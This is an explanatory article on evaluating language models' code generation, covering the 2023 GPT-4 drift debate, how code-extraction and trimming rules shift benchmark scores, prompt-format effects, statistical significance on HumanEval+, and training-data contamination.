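Some press coverage treated the raw results as a loss of skill. Gizmodo, for instance, reported that GPT-4's coding ability had deteriorated. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that the study contained no evidence of such a decline.

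Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability (what it can do) from its behaviour (what it does in response to a particular prompt). They say that capabilities come from the long and expensive first stage of training, and that developers then regularly fine-tune the model, which is much cheaper and can change its behaviour considerably. A model that starts adding code fences has changed its behaviour without losing any ability to program. They complained that the newer model's attempt to be more helpful "counted against it".

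They also wrote, mistakenly, that the researchers had checked only whether the code formed a complete and valid program, not whether it was correct. The first version of the paper, from July 2023, already stated that an answer had to pass the unit tests. The newsletter *ChatGPT Ain’t What It Used to Be* made the same mistake, which is easy to make because of the phrase "directly executable".

Their main objection was sound for the version they had read, which gave only the raw rates and mentioned the extra text as a possible explanation. Since a fenced program failed before any test ran, readers could not tell from those rates whether the code itself had become better or worse. The revised paper, which cites their article, added the results with the extra text removed.

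Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's complaints confirms that they meant the first version of the study. They pointed out that all 500 numbers in its primality test were prime, but the researchers added 500 composite numbers in a revision that August.

Simon Boehm, a deep learning researcher, tested this explanation by removing the code fences from the answers and resubmitting them to LeetCode. The June version of GPT-4 then did significantly better than the March version, according to his account quoted in Finxter's *No, GPT-4 Doesn’t Get Worse Over Time (FUD Debunked)*. An outsider could check this quickly because the researchers had published the models' responses with their data.

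The later results support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that GPT-4 had not become a worse programmer, but they fit less well with the expectation that capability stays largely the same between updates. If the rise to 70% was real, either fine-tuning had improved the model's programming or the June version made better use of an ability it already had.

### Ignoring "the code only"

Chen, Zaharia and Zou disagreed that the formatting was irrelevant. Their prompt asked for code only, an instruction that GPT-4 followed in March and mostly ignored in June. They regard this as a harmful change in its own right, and point out that such a fault is hard to find when the generated code is used inside larger software. The first version of the paper headed its coding section "More Verbose and Less Directly Executable". The revised version changed this to "Less Adherence to Formatting Instructions", which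 describes the result much better.

The revised paper also reports that GPT-4 got worse at following some other instructions. When told not to say "sorry" or "as an AI model" in answer to sensitive questions, it complied 74% of the time in March and 19% in June. In another test, the June version put its answer in square brackets as requested but used a capital letter, which a person would hardly notice but a program checking for an exact match would reject.

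The decline was limited to some tasks. On three simple instructions for editing text, GPT-4's performance changed by no more than four percentage points. It fell much further when the researchers combined two of them, dropping by 24% when the model had to remove quotation marks and add a comma to each word.

Developers had good reason to care about such changes. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, describes how a developer comes to trust a model's behaviour, the behaviour changes without the developer knowing, and the whole application then misbehaves. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that an update could break software this way, and added that the continued existence of a capability is little comfort to users who need a new prompt to use it. The two sides therefore largely agreed about what had happened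 to GPT-4's code, but not about how to describe it.

Someone who prompts a model for "the code only" may want no explanation but have no objection to a code fence. The raw rate of 10% for the June version of GPT-4 was measured with one particular instruction, and an instruction that ruled out Markdown by name might have given a higher rate. In an October talk, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) named this kind of sensitivity to the prompt as one of three hard problems in evaluating language models. They asked whether a result measures something in the model or is an artefact of the prompt.

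The personal web page *A Claude Sonnet 4 regression* reports a similar problem in a later model. In that user's experience, Claude Sonnet 3.7 followed an instruction to leave out formatting, but its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, did not. One user's experience is weak evidence of how common the problem was.

### Two questions that need separate rates

Suppose a developer in 2023 had written a script that saved GPT-4's answer to a file and ran it. On problems like these, switching from the March version to the June version would have cut the script's success rate from about 52% to 10%. If the script had removed code fences first, the same update would have raised the rate from 52% to 70%.

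The first developer needs to know whether software that runs the model's text unchanged will work. The share of raw outputs that pass the tests answers this question, as long as the prompt is the one the developer will use. Someone choosing a model for its programming ability needs to know whether it can solve the task, and the share of extracted programs that pass is the better guide to that. The corresponding validity rates cover only the parsing stage:

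| Rate | Share of answers where | GPT-4, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw validity | the whole output parses | about 10–40% |
| Extracted validity | the extracted code parses | at least 70% |
| Raw pass rate | the whole output passes the tests | 10% |
| Extracted pass rate | the extracted code passes the tests | 70% |

Either pass rate can mislead if reported alone. A model that writes correct programs 70% of the time but wraps most of them in fences can have the same 10% raw pass rate as a model that returns clean code but is right one time in ten. A few lines of software would fix most of the first model's failures but none of the second's. If only the extracted rate were reported, a developer would read that GPT-4 had improved from 52% to 70% and not know that the update could break an existing script. Reporting both rates shows how much the surrounding text lowered the pass rate, which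 was 60 points for GPT-4 in June and none in March.

Whether an added code fence counts as a model failure depends on the prompt. If the prompt asks for code only, a model that adds a fence has failed to follow an instruction, even if the program is correct. If the prompt does not mention format, a fence is an ordinary way to answer, and any failures from running the response unchanged occur mostly because the evaluator did not extract the code. A study therefore needs to report the exact prompt along with the two rates.

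The extracted pass rate also depends on more than programming ability. It varies with how the evaluator extracts the code, and requiring a particular format can change the program that the model writes. Willison (2024) reported that DeepSeek-Coder V2 passed 60.6% of coding tasks when it returned the code in Markdown but 51.1% when it had to put the code inside JSON, a format for structured data. For the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, the difference was only 0.4 percentage points. Removing the wrapper afterwards cannot undo this effect, because the model has already written a different program.

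## How extraction rules change measured scores

Removing the text around the code turned GPT-4's apparent fall from 52% to 10% into a rise. A single code fence around a program is easy to remove, but many raw outputs are messier. A model may return two blocks of code, leave a fence unclosed, or put a sentence between two functions. The evaluator's software then needs a rule for which text counts as the program, and reasonable rules can select different text.

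### Four ways to find the code

The simplest method is to extract the text between code fences, usually with a regular expression, a compact description of a text pattern. The rule must also specify which block to take and what to do if there is none. The evaluation in *GPT-4.1 Sets the Standard in Automated Experiment Design Using Novel Python Libraries* (2025) takes the first block labelled as Python and, if that fails, tries the whole response as code.

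A second method deletes lines that begin with phrases on a preset list, such as "Here is" or "Explanation", so it misses lines that begin with other phrases.

The third method scores each line to decide whether it is code or prose. In *CodeTransBenchmark*, a line gains a point for every programming keyword and operator, and more for features like indentation or a final semicolon. It loses points for a bullet point or list number, and 20 points for a phrase that usually opens an explanation. The line `    return ordered[-2]` therefore scores high, while "Here is the function:" scores low. Ordinary sentences can also gain points, because `for`, `in`, `and` and `not` are Python keywords.

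The fourth method runs parts of the output through a parser and keeps one that parses. *NovelAPIBench* (2026), which tests whether models can use unfamiliar library functions, combines this method with looking for code fences. Its software takes the longest block labelled as Python that parses or, if there is none, the longest block with any label that parses. If no such block exists, it tries a block with no closing fence, and then the whole response. If nothing parses, the answer counts as empty.

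This choice affects which kinds of failure a study reports, as well as the score. Suppose the missing-colon answer to the `second_largest` task arrives inside a code fence. Under the *NovelAPIBench* rule, no block parses, so the answer counts as empty. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) removes the fence first and would then record the answer as a syntax failure because it does not parse. If a rule keeps only code that parses, a syntactic validity of 100% after extraction results from the rule and does not measure how well the model writes valid code.

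### What `evalplus.sanitize` keeps

HumanEval+ comes with its own extraction tool, `evalplus.sanitize`, which reads a file of answers and writes a cleaned copy. According to the EvalPlus documentation, a model's text may not compile because it contains lines of natural language or incomplete extra code. A second command, `evalplus.syncheck`, lists the programs that do not parse, with the reasons. A researcher can run it on both files to compare syntactic validity before and after extraction.

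The command that runs the tests is separate from both. Two teams could therefore take the same answers from the same model, only one team could clean them, and both could report a HumanEval+ score.

A 2024 adaptation of the sanitizing code on Hugging Face shows how the tool works:

1. It tries every run of two or more consecutive lines, and keeps the run that parses and has the most non-blank lines.
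2. Within that run, it keeps imports, classes, variable assignments and functions that contain a `return`.
3. It starts from the function that the tests will call and drops any definition that this function does not use, directly or through another definition.

The second step removes example calls, and the third removes unused helper functions. On most answers this works well, but consider the following raw output:

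````text
```python
def second_largest(numbers):
    return sorted(set(numbers))[-2]
```
You can try it like this:
```python
print(second_largest([4, 9, 7]))
print(second_largest([9, 9, 4]))
print(second_largest([1, 2, 3, 4]))
```
````

The function is correct. A rule that takes the first code block and the rule above give different results:

| Rule | Text selected | What reaches the tests | Result |
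|---|---|---|---|
| First code block | the function | the function | passes |
| Longest run that parses | the three `print` lines | nothing | fails |

The function has only two lines, so the `print` lines are the longest run of lines that parses. The second step then discards them because they define nothing. The extraction step therefore causes a false rejection before any test runs.

The first-block rule can also fail where the longest-run rule succeeds. If the model first shows a one-line example in its own block, such as `sorted(set([9, 9, 4]))`, and then gives the function in a second block, the first-block rule returns only the example, while the longest-run rule returns the function.

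Keeping only functions that contain a `return` suits HumanEval, where tests check returned values. For a task such as sorting a list in place, a correct function may not contain a `return`, and the tool would delete it.

### Eleven models and three procedures

Macedo and colleagues measured the effect of extraction on eleven open models from 2023, with 1 to 47 billion parameters. Each model did 3,820 translations of programs between C, C++, Go, Java and Python. A translation counted as correct if it gave the right output on the tests.

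The main prompt told the models to respond with code only, but just 26.4% of the sampled outputs were plain code. The other 73.6% needed processing. (The paper's abstract gives 26.4% as the lowest share that needed processing, which contradicts these detailed results.) A shorter prompt without the instruction produced 59.5% plain code. The models added explanatory text to 59% of their answers when told not to, and to 33% when the prompt did not mention it. The shorter prompt ended with a label such as "Python Code:", which may have led the models to start writing code immediately.

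The researchers then compared three procedures:

- **Raw output:** they compiled or ran the answers to the code-only prompt unchanged.
- **Pattern match:** they took the same answers and extracted the first fenced block.
- **Controlled prompt and pattern match:** a new prompt asked for the code inside a fence and ended by opening one, so the model only had to write the program and close the fence.

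The table gives the average for all eleven models and the results for four of them, as the percentage of correct translations:

| Model | Raw output | Pattern match | Controlled prompt and pattern match |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 13B | 18.51 | 0 | 38.12 |
| WizardCoder Python 34B | 0 | 15.42 | 43.85 |
| Magicoder-S-CL 7B | 0 | 43.12 | 43.30 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1.28 | 35.60 | 0 |
| Average of eleven | 4.92 | 20.98 | 31.92 |

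On raw output, CodeLlama 13B was the best model and WizardCoder Python 34B solved nothing. With the controlled prompt, WizardCoder came first.

Extraction also lowered some scores. The extraction pattern had no fallback for answers without a code fence. It found a code block in fewer than 1% of CodeLlama 13B's answers, so that model's score fell from 18.51% to 0%, although many of its answers had been usable without extraction.

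Mixtral failed for a different reason. After the controlled prompt opened a code fence, Mixtral wrote some introductory text and then opened a new fence. The pattern captured the introduction between the two fences instead of the code. The software recorded a match for 60% of Mixtral's answers, but none of the extracted texts compiled. A high match rate is therefore poor evidence that extraction worked, and someone has to check the extracted text.

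The first two columns show scores for the same answers, so extraction alone explains the difference between them. The last column also involves a new prompt, which could have changed the programs. Magicoder-S-CL already used fences in almost every answer, and its score hardly moved, which suggests that the new prompt did not change the programs much. Across the eleven models, the share of answers with a match rose from 53% to 93%, which probably accounts for most of the gain.

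These results also cast doubt on some counts of compile errors. An earlier study of translations from the same collection found that 78% of the failures were compile errors, and Macedo and colleagues suspect that formatting caused many of them. Formatting could also have caused many of the compile errors in the LeetCode results, where they made up 63% of rejected submissions. Arefin extracted the code block from each response before submitting it, but LeetCode would report any text left over from a failed extraction as a compile error. Arefin kept the raw responses, so another researcher could count such cases.

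### Four rules applied to the same answers

*CodeTransBenchmark* provides a cleaner comparison, because it applies four extraction rules to the same translations. It covers eight open models small enough to run on a local machine. The prompt showed an example answer inside a code fence and asked for the same format. These are the percentages of correct translations for five of the models:

| Model | Remove fences | Also drop known phrases | Take fenced block only | Score lines and repair fences |
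|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codestral | 23.68 | 53.30 | 53.57 | 56.29 |
| Dolphin-Mixtral | 24.43 | 26.02 | 25.25 | 27.53 |
| Mixtral | 15.61 | 21.52 | 5.40 | 23.14 |
| Llama 3 | 11.25 | 17.41 | 0 | 17.91 |
| Phi-3 | 8.86 | 8.86 | 0 | 9.75 |

Codestral scores just below Dolphin-Mixtral when the software only deletes the code fences, but nearly 29 points above it with line scoring. More than half of Codestral's correct programs had prose next to them, and deleting the fences left that prose in the file.

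Llama 3 scores either 0% or 17.91%, depending on the extraction rule. The rule that takes only the fenced block assumes that the prompt ends with an opening code fence and that the model continues from it. The controlled prompt that Mixtral ignored ends this way. Llama 3 tended to begin with a remark about the code instead of continuing from the fence.

Line scoring gave the highest result for all eight models. The average was 21.2% with line scoring and 13.9% with fence removal, and Codestral accounts for more than half of that difference.

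The extraction rule that gives the highest score is usually the most accurate, because a badly extracted program is unlikely to pass the tests. Even the best rule may miss some correct programs, so 56.29% is probably a slight underestimate of the share of Codestral's translations that were correct.

Some evaluation software repairs the code as well as extracting it, so the score measures the model and the repair software together. The *CodeTransBenchmark* software renames the main class of a Java program to match its file name, which the Java compiler can require. The pipeline for class-level test suites corrects inconsistent indentation, which can make Python code invalid. Someone who pasted the model's original answer into a file would still encounter these faults.

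### Code fences in a diffusion model's repairs

A diffusion language model works on a whole sequence at once rather than strictly from left to right. It fills in blank positions and can replace tokens it has already written if it now assigns them a low probability, so a code fence can appear in unusual places.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Corrective Diffusion Language Models*, tested how well diffusion language models repair code. They replaced one token in each correct program, kept the altered versions that failed the programs' tests, and asked the model to fix them. Their HumanEval+ results therefore measure how well a model makes small repairs, whereas an ordinary HumanEval+ score measures how well it writes a function from a description.

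One study compared the original LLaDA-8B model with two versions trained further, one by the conventional method and the other by a corrective method that also teaches the model to recognise wrong tokens. The training data contained Markdown, and both trained versions learned to write code fences. The HumanEval+ programs had blank lines at the start and end, which the models were free to edit. After one round of repair, 95% of the corrective model's programs contained a fence, compared with none of the original model's.

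| Model | Repaired, raw output | Repaired, text cut at the first fence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61% | 61% |
| Conventional training | 13% | 60% |
| Corrective training | 2% | 74% |

The corrective model is the worst of the three on raw output and the best after extraction.

Cutting the text at the first fence works if the fence comes after the program. When the corrective model had four rounds to revise its answer, it also wrote an opening fence above the program in 221 of 511 cases. The cut then removed the whole program, and the answer failed. Zhang and colleagues therefore scored the same programs again with a rule that deletes the fences and keeps the code. They also tried deleting any leftover line that contained only the label `python`:

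| Rule | After one round | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Cut at the first fence | 74.2% | 37.5% |
| Delete the fences | 77.2% | 70.1% |
| Delete the fences and leftover labels | 78.7% | 75.6% |

Extra rounds of repair seem to halve the model's success rate under the first rule but lower it by three points under the second. The researchers wrote the second rule only after finding the problem, and kept the first for their main results. This avoids choosing a rule because it favours their own method, but the main results therefore understate how well the corrective model did after four rounds.

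### When trimming removes correct code

Code editors often use a model to fill a gap in existing code. The model receives the text before and after the gap. Models commonly write more than the gap needs, so benchmarks trim the answer.

Ahmad, Majumdar and Ginsburg (2025), in *From Output to Evaluation*, tested whether trimming is still necessary. They trained versions of Qwen2.5-Coder on about a million gap-filling examples and scored the answers with and without the benchmark's trimming rules. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model on gaps cut from HumanEval solutions:

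| Gap | Trimming rule | Raw answer | Trimmed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One whole line | keep one line | 91.6% | 88.7% |
| Several whole lines | keep as many lines as the reference | 67.4% | 61.0% |
| A random stretch of text | remove text that repeats what surrounds the gap | 34.2% | 43.0% |

The averages are almost identical, at 64.4% and 64.2%, and hide the opposite effects.

One of their examples shows how trimming can make a correct answer fail. The function counts the even and odd digits of a number, and the missing line is `for i in str(abs(num)):`. The model filled the gap with five lines that also work. The first four convert the number to text without any minus sign, and the fifth starts a loop over the digits. The one-line rule keeps only the first, `if num < 0:`. The code after the gap is already indented, so the trimmed program still parses. For 123, however, it skips the counting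 and returns zero even and zero odd digits, so the benchmark records what looks like a mistake in the model's logic.

A random gap can start in the middle of a word. If the code before the gap ends with `return sor` and the model's answer begins with `return sorted(`, joining them produces invalid Python. The overlap rule removes the repeated `return sor` from the start of the answer because it matches the text just before the gap.

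Ahmad and colleagues recommend this rule for all gap-filling tasks, but it can go wrong when the repetition is intended. For example, if the text before the gap is `round(`, the right answer may be `(a + b) / 2`. The rule deletes the second opening bracket as a repeat, which leaves the brackets unbalanced.

The original 7B model had no special training in filling gaps, and trimming raised its score from 47.1% to 53.3% on single lines and from 0.9% to 12.4% on random stretches. A rule that helps one model can lower the score of a newer one that has learned where to stop.

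In *Evaluation of LLMs on Syntax-Aware Code Fill-in-the-Middle Tasks*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trim answers according to the structure of the program instead of to a fixed number of lines. For a missing block of code, their software removes lines from the end of the answer until the rest is a complete block and the surrounding code keeps its original structure. This would keep all five lines in the digit example if the benchmark allowed a block there. They introduced the method because they found that inconsistent trimming had skewed earlier comparisons between models.

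### Does a required format change the program?

All the extraction rules so far apply after the model has finished writing. A required format can also affect what the model writes, as the drop in DeepSeek-Coder V2's results with JSON suggested. Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) tested this on HumanEval+ in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*.

The prompts varied in three ways. They asked for a free-form answer, a JSON object, or code between XML tags such as `<code>`. They assigned no persona, a general developer persona, or an expert one. They also included no urgency, a request for care, or a story about an emergency in which the developer's job was at risk. Five OpenAI models each answered all 164 problems once under each of the 27 combinations.

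The extraction software was different for each format. For JSON, it tried an ordinary JSON parser, then a pattern match, then automatic repair. A line break inside a JSON string is written as `\n`, but some models wrote `\\n`, which a JSON parser reads as a backslash followed by the letter n. This put the whole program on one line, and almost every affected program failed unless the software corrected the error.

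Averaged over all personas and levels of urgency, the effect of the format was small:

| Model | Free-form | JSON | XML |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 75.4% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | 83.6% | 81.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 87.6% | 88.6% | 88.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.2% | 88.2% | 89.1% |

JSON lowered the two GPT-4o models' scores by about 2.7 points, or four to five problems, while XML raised them. Scores for the GPT-4.1 models, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions more closely, changed by about a point at most.

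Jadhav and colleagues give more emphasis to combined prompt changes. For GPT-4o-mini, they added up the separate effects of JSON, an expert persona and a request for care, and predicted a score of 85.4%. The actual score was 73.2%, which they describe as a degradation of 12.2 points. However, the model scored 73.8% with none of the three changes, so it solved only one fewer problem with all of them. The prediction was too high because each change had seemed to help on its own, but the gains did not add up. That would be expected if, for example, each change fixed the same few failures seen with the plain prompt.

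The strongest statistical result reported for this model compares its best single-change condition (82.9%) with its worst condition combining all three changes (73.2%). Picking the two extremes after seeing the results exaggerates the evidence. Adding the persona and the request for care to the JSON-only condition lowered the score from 79.3% to 73.2%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.076). The harm is clearer for GPT-4o, which solved seven fewer problems with JSON and a general persona than with the plain prompt.

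The four models in the table could return at most 512 tokens, which makes all of these differences hard to interpret. Most HumanEval solutions are shorter than that, but an answer that opens with a long explanation might reach the limit before the function is complete. A JSON answer also uses tokens on quotation marks and backslashes, and if the limit cuts it off, the object is no longer valid JSON. A format could therefore change the score just by making answers longer or shorter. JSON changed the score by only a few problems on average, so a few truncated answers could produce that effect. Counting the answers that reached the limit under each format, or repeating the test with a higher limit, would show how much truncation matters.

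The results for o3-mini, a reasoning model, point to another problem with the comparison. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, including its hidden reasoning, it scored 59.8% with the plain prompt, 88.6% with JSON and 88.1% with XML. Every other combination scored at least 77%, including those that only assigned a persona, which made almost no difference to the other models. Jadhav and colleagues suggest that a format gives the model a useful template, but that would not explain the gains from a persona alone. Gains from such varied changes suggest that something went wrong with the plain prompt. They describe that prompt as the function signature with no instruction, so the model may have answered in a form that the free-form extraction rule could not handle.

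The study is only weak evidence that JSON makes a model write worse code, because each format had a different extraction rule, the output limit was tight, and the effect nearly disappears in the newer models.

### Tool calls and edit formats in coding agents

Coding agents avoid much of this guesswork by giving the model tools. To create a file, the model issues a tool call, a structured request with separate fields for the tool's name, the file's location and the file's contents. The agent's software writes the contents field to the file. Any explanation goes into an ordinary message, so no rule has to separate it from the code.

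Formatting can still cause failures within the tool call itself. Tool calls often use JSON, so a model can make the same line-break mistake that Jadhav and colleagues had to correct. It can also put a code fence inside the contents field, and the fence then becomes part of the file.

Changing an existing file requires an edit format. The model can rewrite the whole file, or it can give the old text and its replacement. A repair of the duplicates answer might look like this:

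```text
BEFORE:     return sorted(numbers)[-2]
AFTER:      return sorted(set(numbers))[-2]
```

The software searches the file for the first text and replaces it with the second. If the model reproduces the line wrongly, even by one space, an exact search finds nothing. If the line occurs twice, the software cannot determine which one to change. Rewriting the whole file avoids both problems, but it takes longer and may alter lines that were already correct.

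Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches on a small scale in their repair tests. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, repaired 79.0% of the programs when it returned only the old text and its replacement, and 80.2% when it rewrote the whole function. The short edits needed about a third as many generation steps. Each program was a single function with one wrong token, so the result is weak evidence about edits across a large project.

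An agent can also correct a formatting mistake, unlike a model that gets only one attempt at a HumanEval problem. If an edit does not apply, the software can return an error message and the model can try again. A stray Markdown fence in a Python file causes a syntax error when the agent runs the file, so the agent can remove it before submitting.

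## What a high score shows now

If evaluators extract the model's code carefully and use repaired tests, a HumanEval+ score of 93% means the model solved about 153 of 164 short Python problems. GPT-4, the best model in 2023, solved 125. Many models now do better, and some of them saw the problems in training, so a high score is less informative about a model than it once was.

### Scores in 2026

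*You Don't Need Public Tests to Generate Correct Code* (2026) reports that current models solve more than 90% of HumanEval and MBPP, but warns that contamination makes such figures suspect. Scores on HumanEval+ are a little lower. In *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 29 models on HumanEval+, including their own family of open coding models. The five models in the smallest size group scored between 71% and 82%. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 94.5%. Its programs had passed HumanEval's original tests on all 164 problems, but nine of them failed HumanEval+.

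Newer models score higher still. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) measured 96.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 96.1% for Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model with 31 billion parameters. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 81.3%.

A benchmark is saturated when so many models score near the top that it no longer separates them. *Stable-DiffCoder* (2026), a report on a diffusion model for code, gives results on HumanEval and HumanEval+ but describes HumanEval as saturated. It adds MHPP, a set of harder Python problems, to separate strong models.

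HumanEval is still common in work on base models, probably because its prompts are unfinished programs that a base model can continue. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports HumanEval scores of 76.8% for the larger of DeepSeek's two new base models, 69.5% for the smaller and 62.8% for their predecessor. *daVinci-LLM* (2026), a study of pretraining (the long first stage of training), also uses HumanEval and EvalPlus.

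DeepSeek and the IQuest developers now emphasise other benchmarks for their finished models. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) highlights a Codeforces rating and a score of 74.2% on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks written from scratch for 91 code repositories. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) highlights SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE.

Two reports can give quite different scores for the same model. DeepSeek reported 69.5% for its smaller base model, while *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports 76.4%, the best result from several prompt templates. Jadhav and colleagues varied only the prompt, and the best and worst of 27 versions differed by 6.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 12.8 for GPT-4o.

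### Which differences are large enough to matter

Each of HumanEval's 164 problems is worth 0.61 percentage points. The standard error of a 90% score is √(0.90 × 0.10 / 164), or about 2.3 percentage points.

If a model solves 148 of the 164 problems (90.2%), the 95% interval for its success rate on other problems of the same kind is about 85% to 94%. Running the same 164 problems again would not narrow this interval.

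A paired comparison of two models, such as the two GPT-4 versions, depends only on the problems that one model solves and the other fails. If the models were equally good, each of these problems would be as likely to favor one model as the other.

Suppose model A solves 152 problems and model B solves 148. The first two rows of the table show two ways this could happen, and the last two show a lead of six problems:

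| Only A solves | Only B solves | A's lead | Chance of a split at least this uneven if the models are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 2.4 points | 12.5% |
| 10 | 6 | 2.4 points | 45% |
| 6 | 0 | 3.7 points | 3% |
| 12 | 6 | 3.7 points | 24% |

A lead of four problems is therefore weak evidence, even if B never solves a problem that A fails. With a lead of five, the chance is still 6% at best. If each model answers once, a lead must be at least six problems, or 3.7 points, to meet the usual 5% standard. Even a larger lead may not meet it, as the last row shows.

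In Yang and colleagues' results, the eight best models on HumanEval+ are within five problems of each other, too small a gap to rank them. A table of overall scores doesn't show which problems each model solved, so readers can't run the paired test on the other models.

*DeepSeek-V4* treats scores no more than 0.3 points apart as equal on all of its benchmarks, some of which have thousands of questions. This rule has no effect on HumanEval, where the smallest possible difference between two scores is 0.6 points.

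Generating several answers per problem reduces the noise from random sampling, but the benchmark still has only 164 problems. Kadam tested different ways of prompting the same model, using paired comparisons over repeated runs. The 95% margin was ±1.4 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and ±4.6 points for gpt-oss-120b. The stronger model probably has the smaller margin because it solves nearly every problem under any prompt, so its results can differ on only a few.

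### How benchmark problems get into training data

HumanEval's handwritten problems were new to Codex, but OpenAI then published them with their solutions, so later models may have trained on them. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes several ways this can happen. Developers may collect a code repository that contains the benchmark, or a blog post that explains a solution. The examples used for instruction tuning may contain similar questions, and some developers may deliberately add benchmark problems to raise their scores.

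The most direct check is to search for runs of words that occur in both the benchmark and the training data. This requires access to the training data and misses paraphrases and translations. Searches for copied code can also compare the structure of programs, which does not change when someone renames the variables. Kadam's review cites a study that found substantial overlap between popular code benchmarks and open training datasets, and found that models scored higher on the overlapping problems.

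### Models that recite HumanEval

Qin and colleagues checked for leaked problems with a method that doesn't need the training data. They gave base models a few solved HumanEval problems and another to solve, then let each model keep writing after its answer. They compared this extra text with the rest of the benchmark and counted a problem as leaked only if the model reproduced its whole prompt and reference solution. They ignored differences in spacing and capitalization, but did not count a different working program as a match.

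After solving problem 66, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out problems 67 to 70 in order, with their solutions, although none of this text was in the input. It also reproduced a spelling mistake, "examble", from the original.

HumanEval+ has nearly the same prompts but different reference solutions, so the last three columns count a problem as recited if the model reproduced its prompt:

| Base model | HumanEval problems recited with solution | HumanEval+ prompts recited | HumanEval+ score | Score with no credit for recited problems |
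|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 17.7% | 77.7% | 63.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 23.2% | 70.7% | 54.0% |
| Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 22.0% |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 98.8% | 84.8% | 1.2% |

The last column does not estimate ability, because a model might have solved some of the recited problems unaided. Only two problems remain to judge ERNIE on.

Under the strict rule, which requires the solution as well as the prompt, ERNIE reproduced only 6.1% of HumanEval+. This figure understates the contamination, because the model had memorised the older solutions to the same problems and nearly all of the HumanEval+ prompts.

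A correct solution passes whether there are seven tests or 764, so extra tests cannot show whether the model memorised it. They can catch a memorised solution only if it is wrong. Eighteen of HumanEval's original reference solutions were defective, so a model that reproduced all the originals would score about 89% on HumanEval+. This may partly explain why ERNIE scored 100% on HumanEval but 84.8% on HumanEval+.

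The four models differ so much that each has to be checked for contamination separately. An earlier survey, *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025), found that most models were below its threshold for high contamination on popular benchmarks, and that the largest models tended to have the lowest contamination scores. The paper concludes that none of those models had trained directly on the benchmark data. But a model may have learned from a problem without being able to recite it, so a negative result from either method is weaker evidence than a positive one.

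### Changed problems and new problems

Another way to detect memorisation is to change a familiar problem. EvoEval uses a language model to turn HumanEval problems into new ones. A model that does worse on the new versions may have memorised the originals, but the new versions may also be harder.

MaxxBench makes small changes to the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks and updates the tests to match. When Qin and colleagues ran it, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 62.5%, down from 75.8% on the original tasks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 68.0%, down from 83.8%. The researchers suggest that the models had overfitted to the original tasks. Judging from the scores alone, the changes could also have made the tasks harder.

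Problems published after a model's training cutoff, the date of its latest training data, provide a cleaner test because the model cannot have memorised them. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2025) collects 612 dated problems from contests on LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model solved roughly 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 but almost none of those from September, when, according to the paper, the DeepSeek models were released. Codestral, a code model from the French company Mistral, solved 36.5% of the problems published up to January 2024 and 28.3% of later ones.

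A general rise in difficulty could produce a similar fall, but it should affect all models at about the same time. In these results, scores fell at different times for different models, matching their release or cutoff dates. The falls occurred mainly on LeetCode problems, while AtCoder scores stayed fairly stable, so contamination can affect one source of problems much more than another.

LiveCodeBench needs new problems to remain useful. According to Kadam, its latest release has 1,055 problems but includes none from after April 2025, so it has no new problems for a model with a later training cutoff. Kadam therefore used 155 problems from Codeforces contests held after 1 July 2026.

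### What HumanEval+ predicts

Jain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between models' scores on HumanEval+ and on the easy contest problems in LiveCodeBench. Base models and closed models did about equally well on both benchmarks. Many fine-tuned open models did well on HumanEval+ but much worse on LiveCodeBench, which suggests that their extra training had prepared them for problems like HumanEval's. One DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 60% on HumanEval+ and 26% on the easy LiveCodeBench problems.

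The relationship is weaker among recent strong models. Yang and colleagues also ran BigCodeBench, whose tasks involve more complex instructions and more use of libraries, and Terminal-Bench 2.0, where an agent has to complete tasks such as building software or configuring a service through a command line. Three models tied on HumanEval+:

| Model | HumanEval+ | BigCodeBench | LiveCodeBench v6 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
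|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93.3% | 53.3% | 87.1% | 59.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 51.4% | 73.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 93.3% | 44.1% | 74.1% | 3.4% |
| GLM-4.7 | 79.9% | 45.7% | 84.9% | 41.0% |

GLM-4.7 had the lowest HumanEval+ score of the 20 larger and closed models but the fifth-highest score on LiveCodeBench.

Across those 20 models, the correlation between HumanEval+ and Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores is only 0.27. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.6. Adding the nine smaller models raises the measured correlation to 0.56. HumanEval+ can therefore still separate weak models from strong ones, but it is little help in predicting which strong model would make the better agent.

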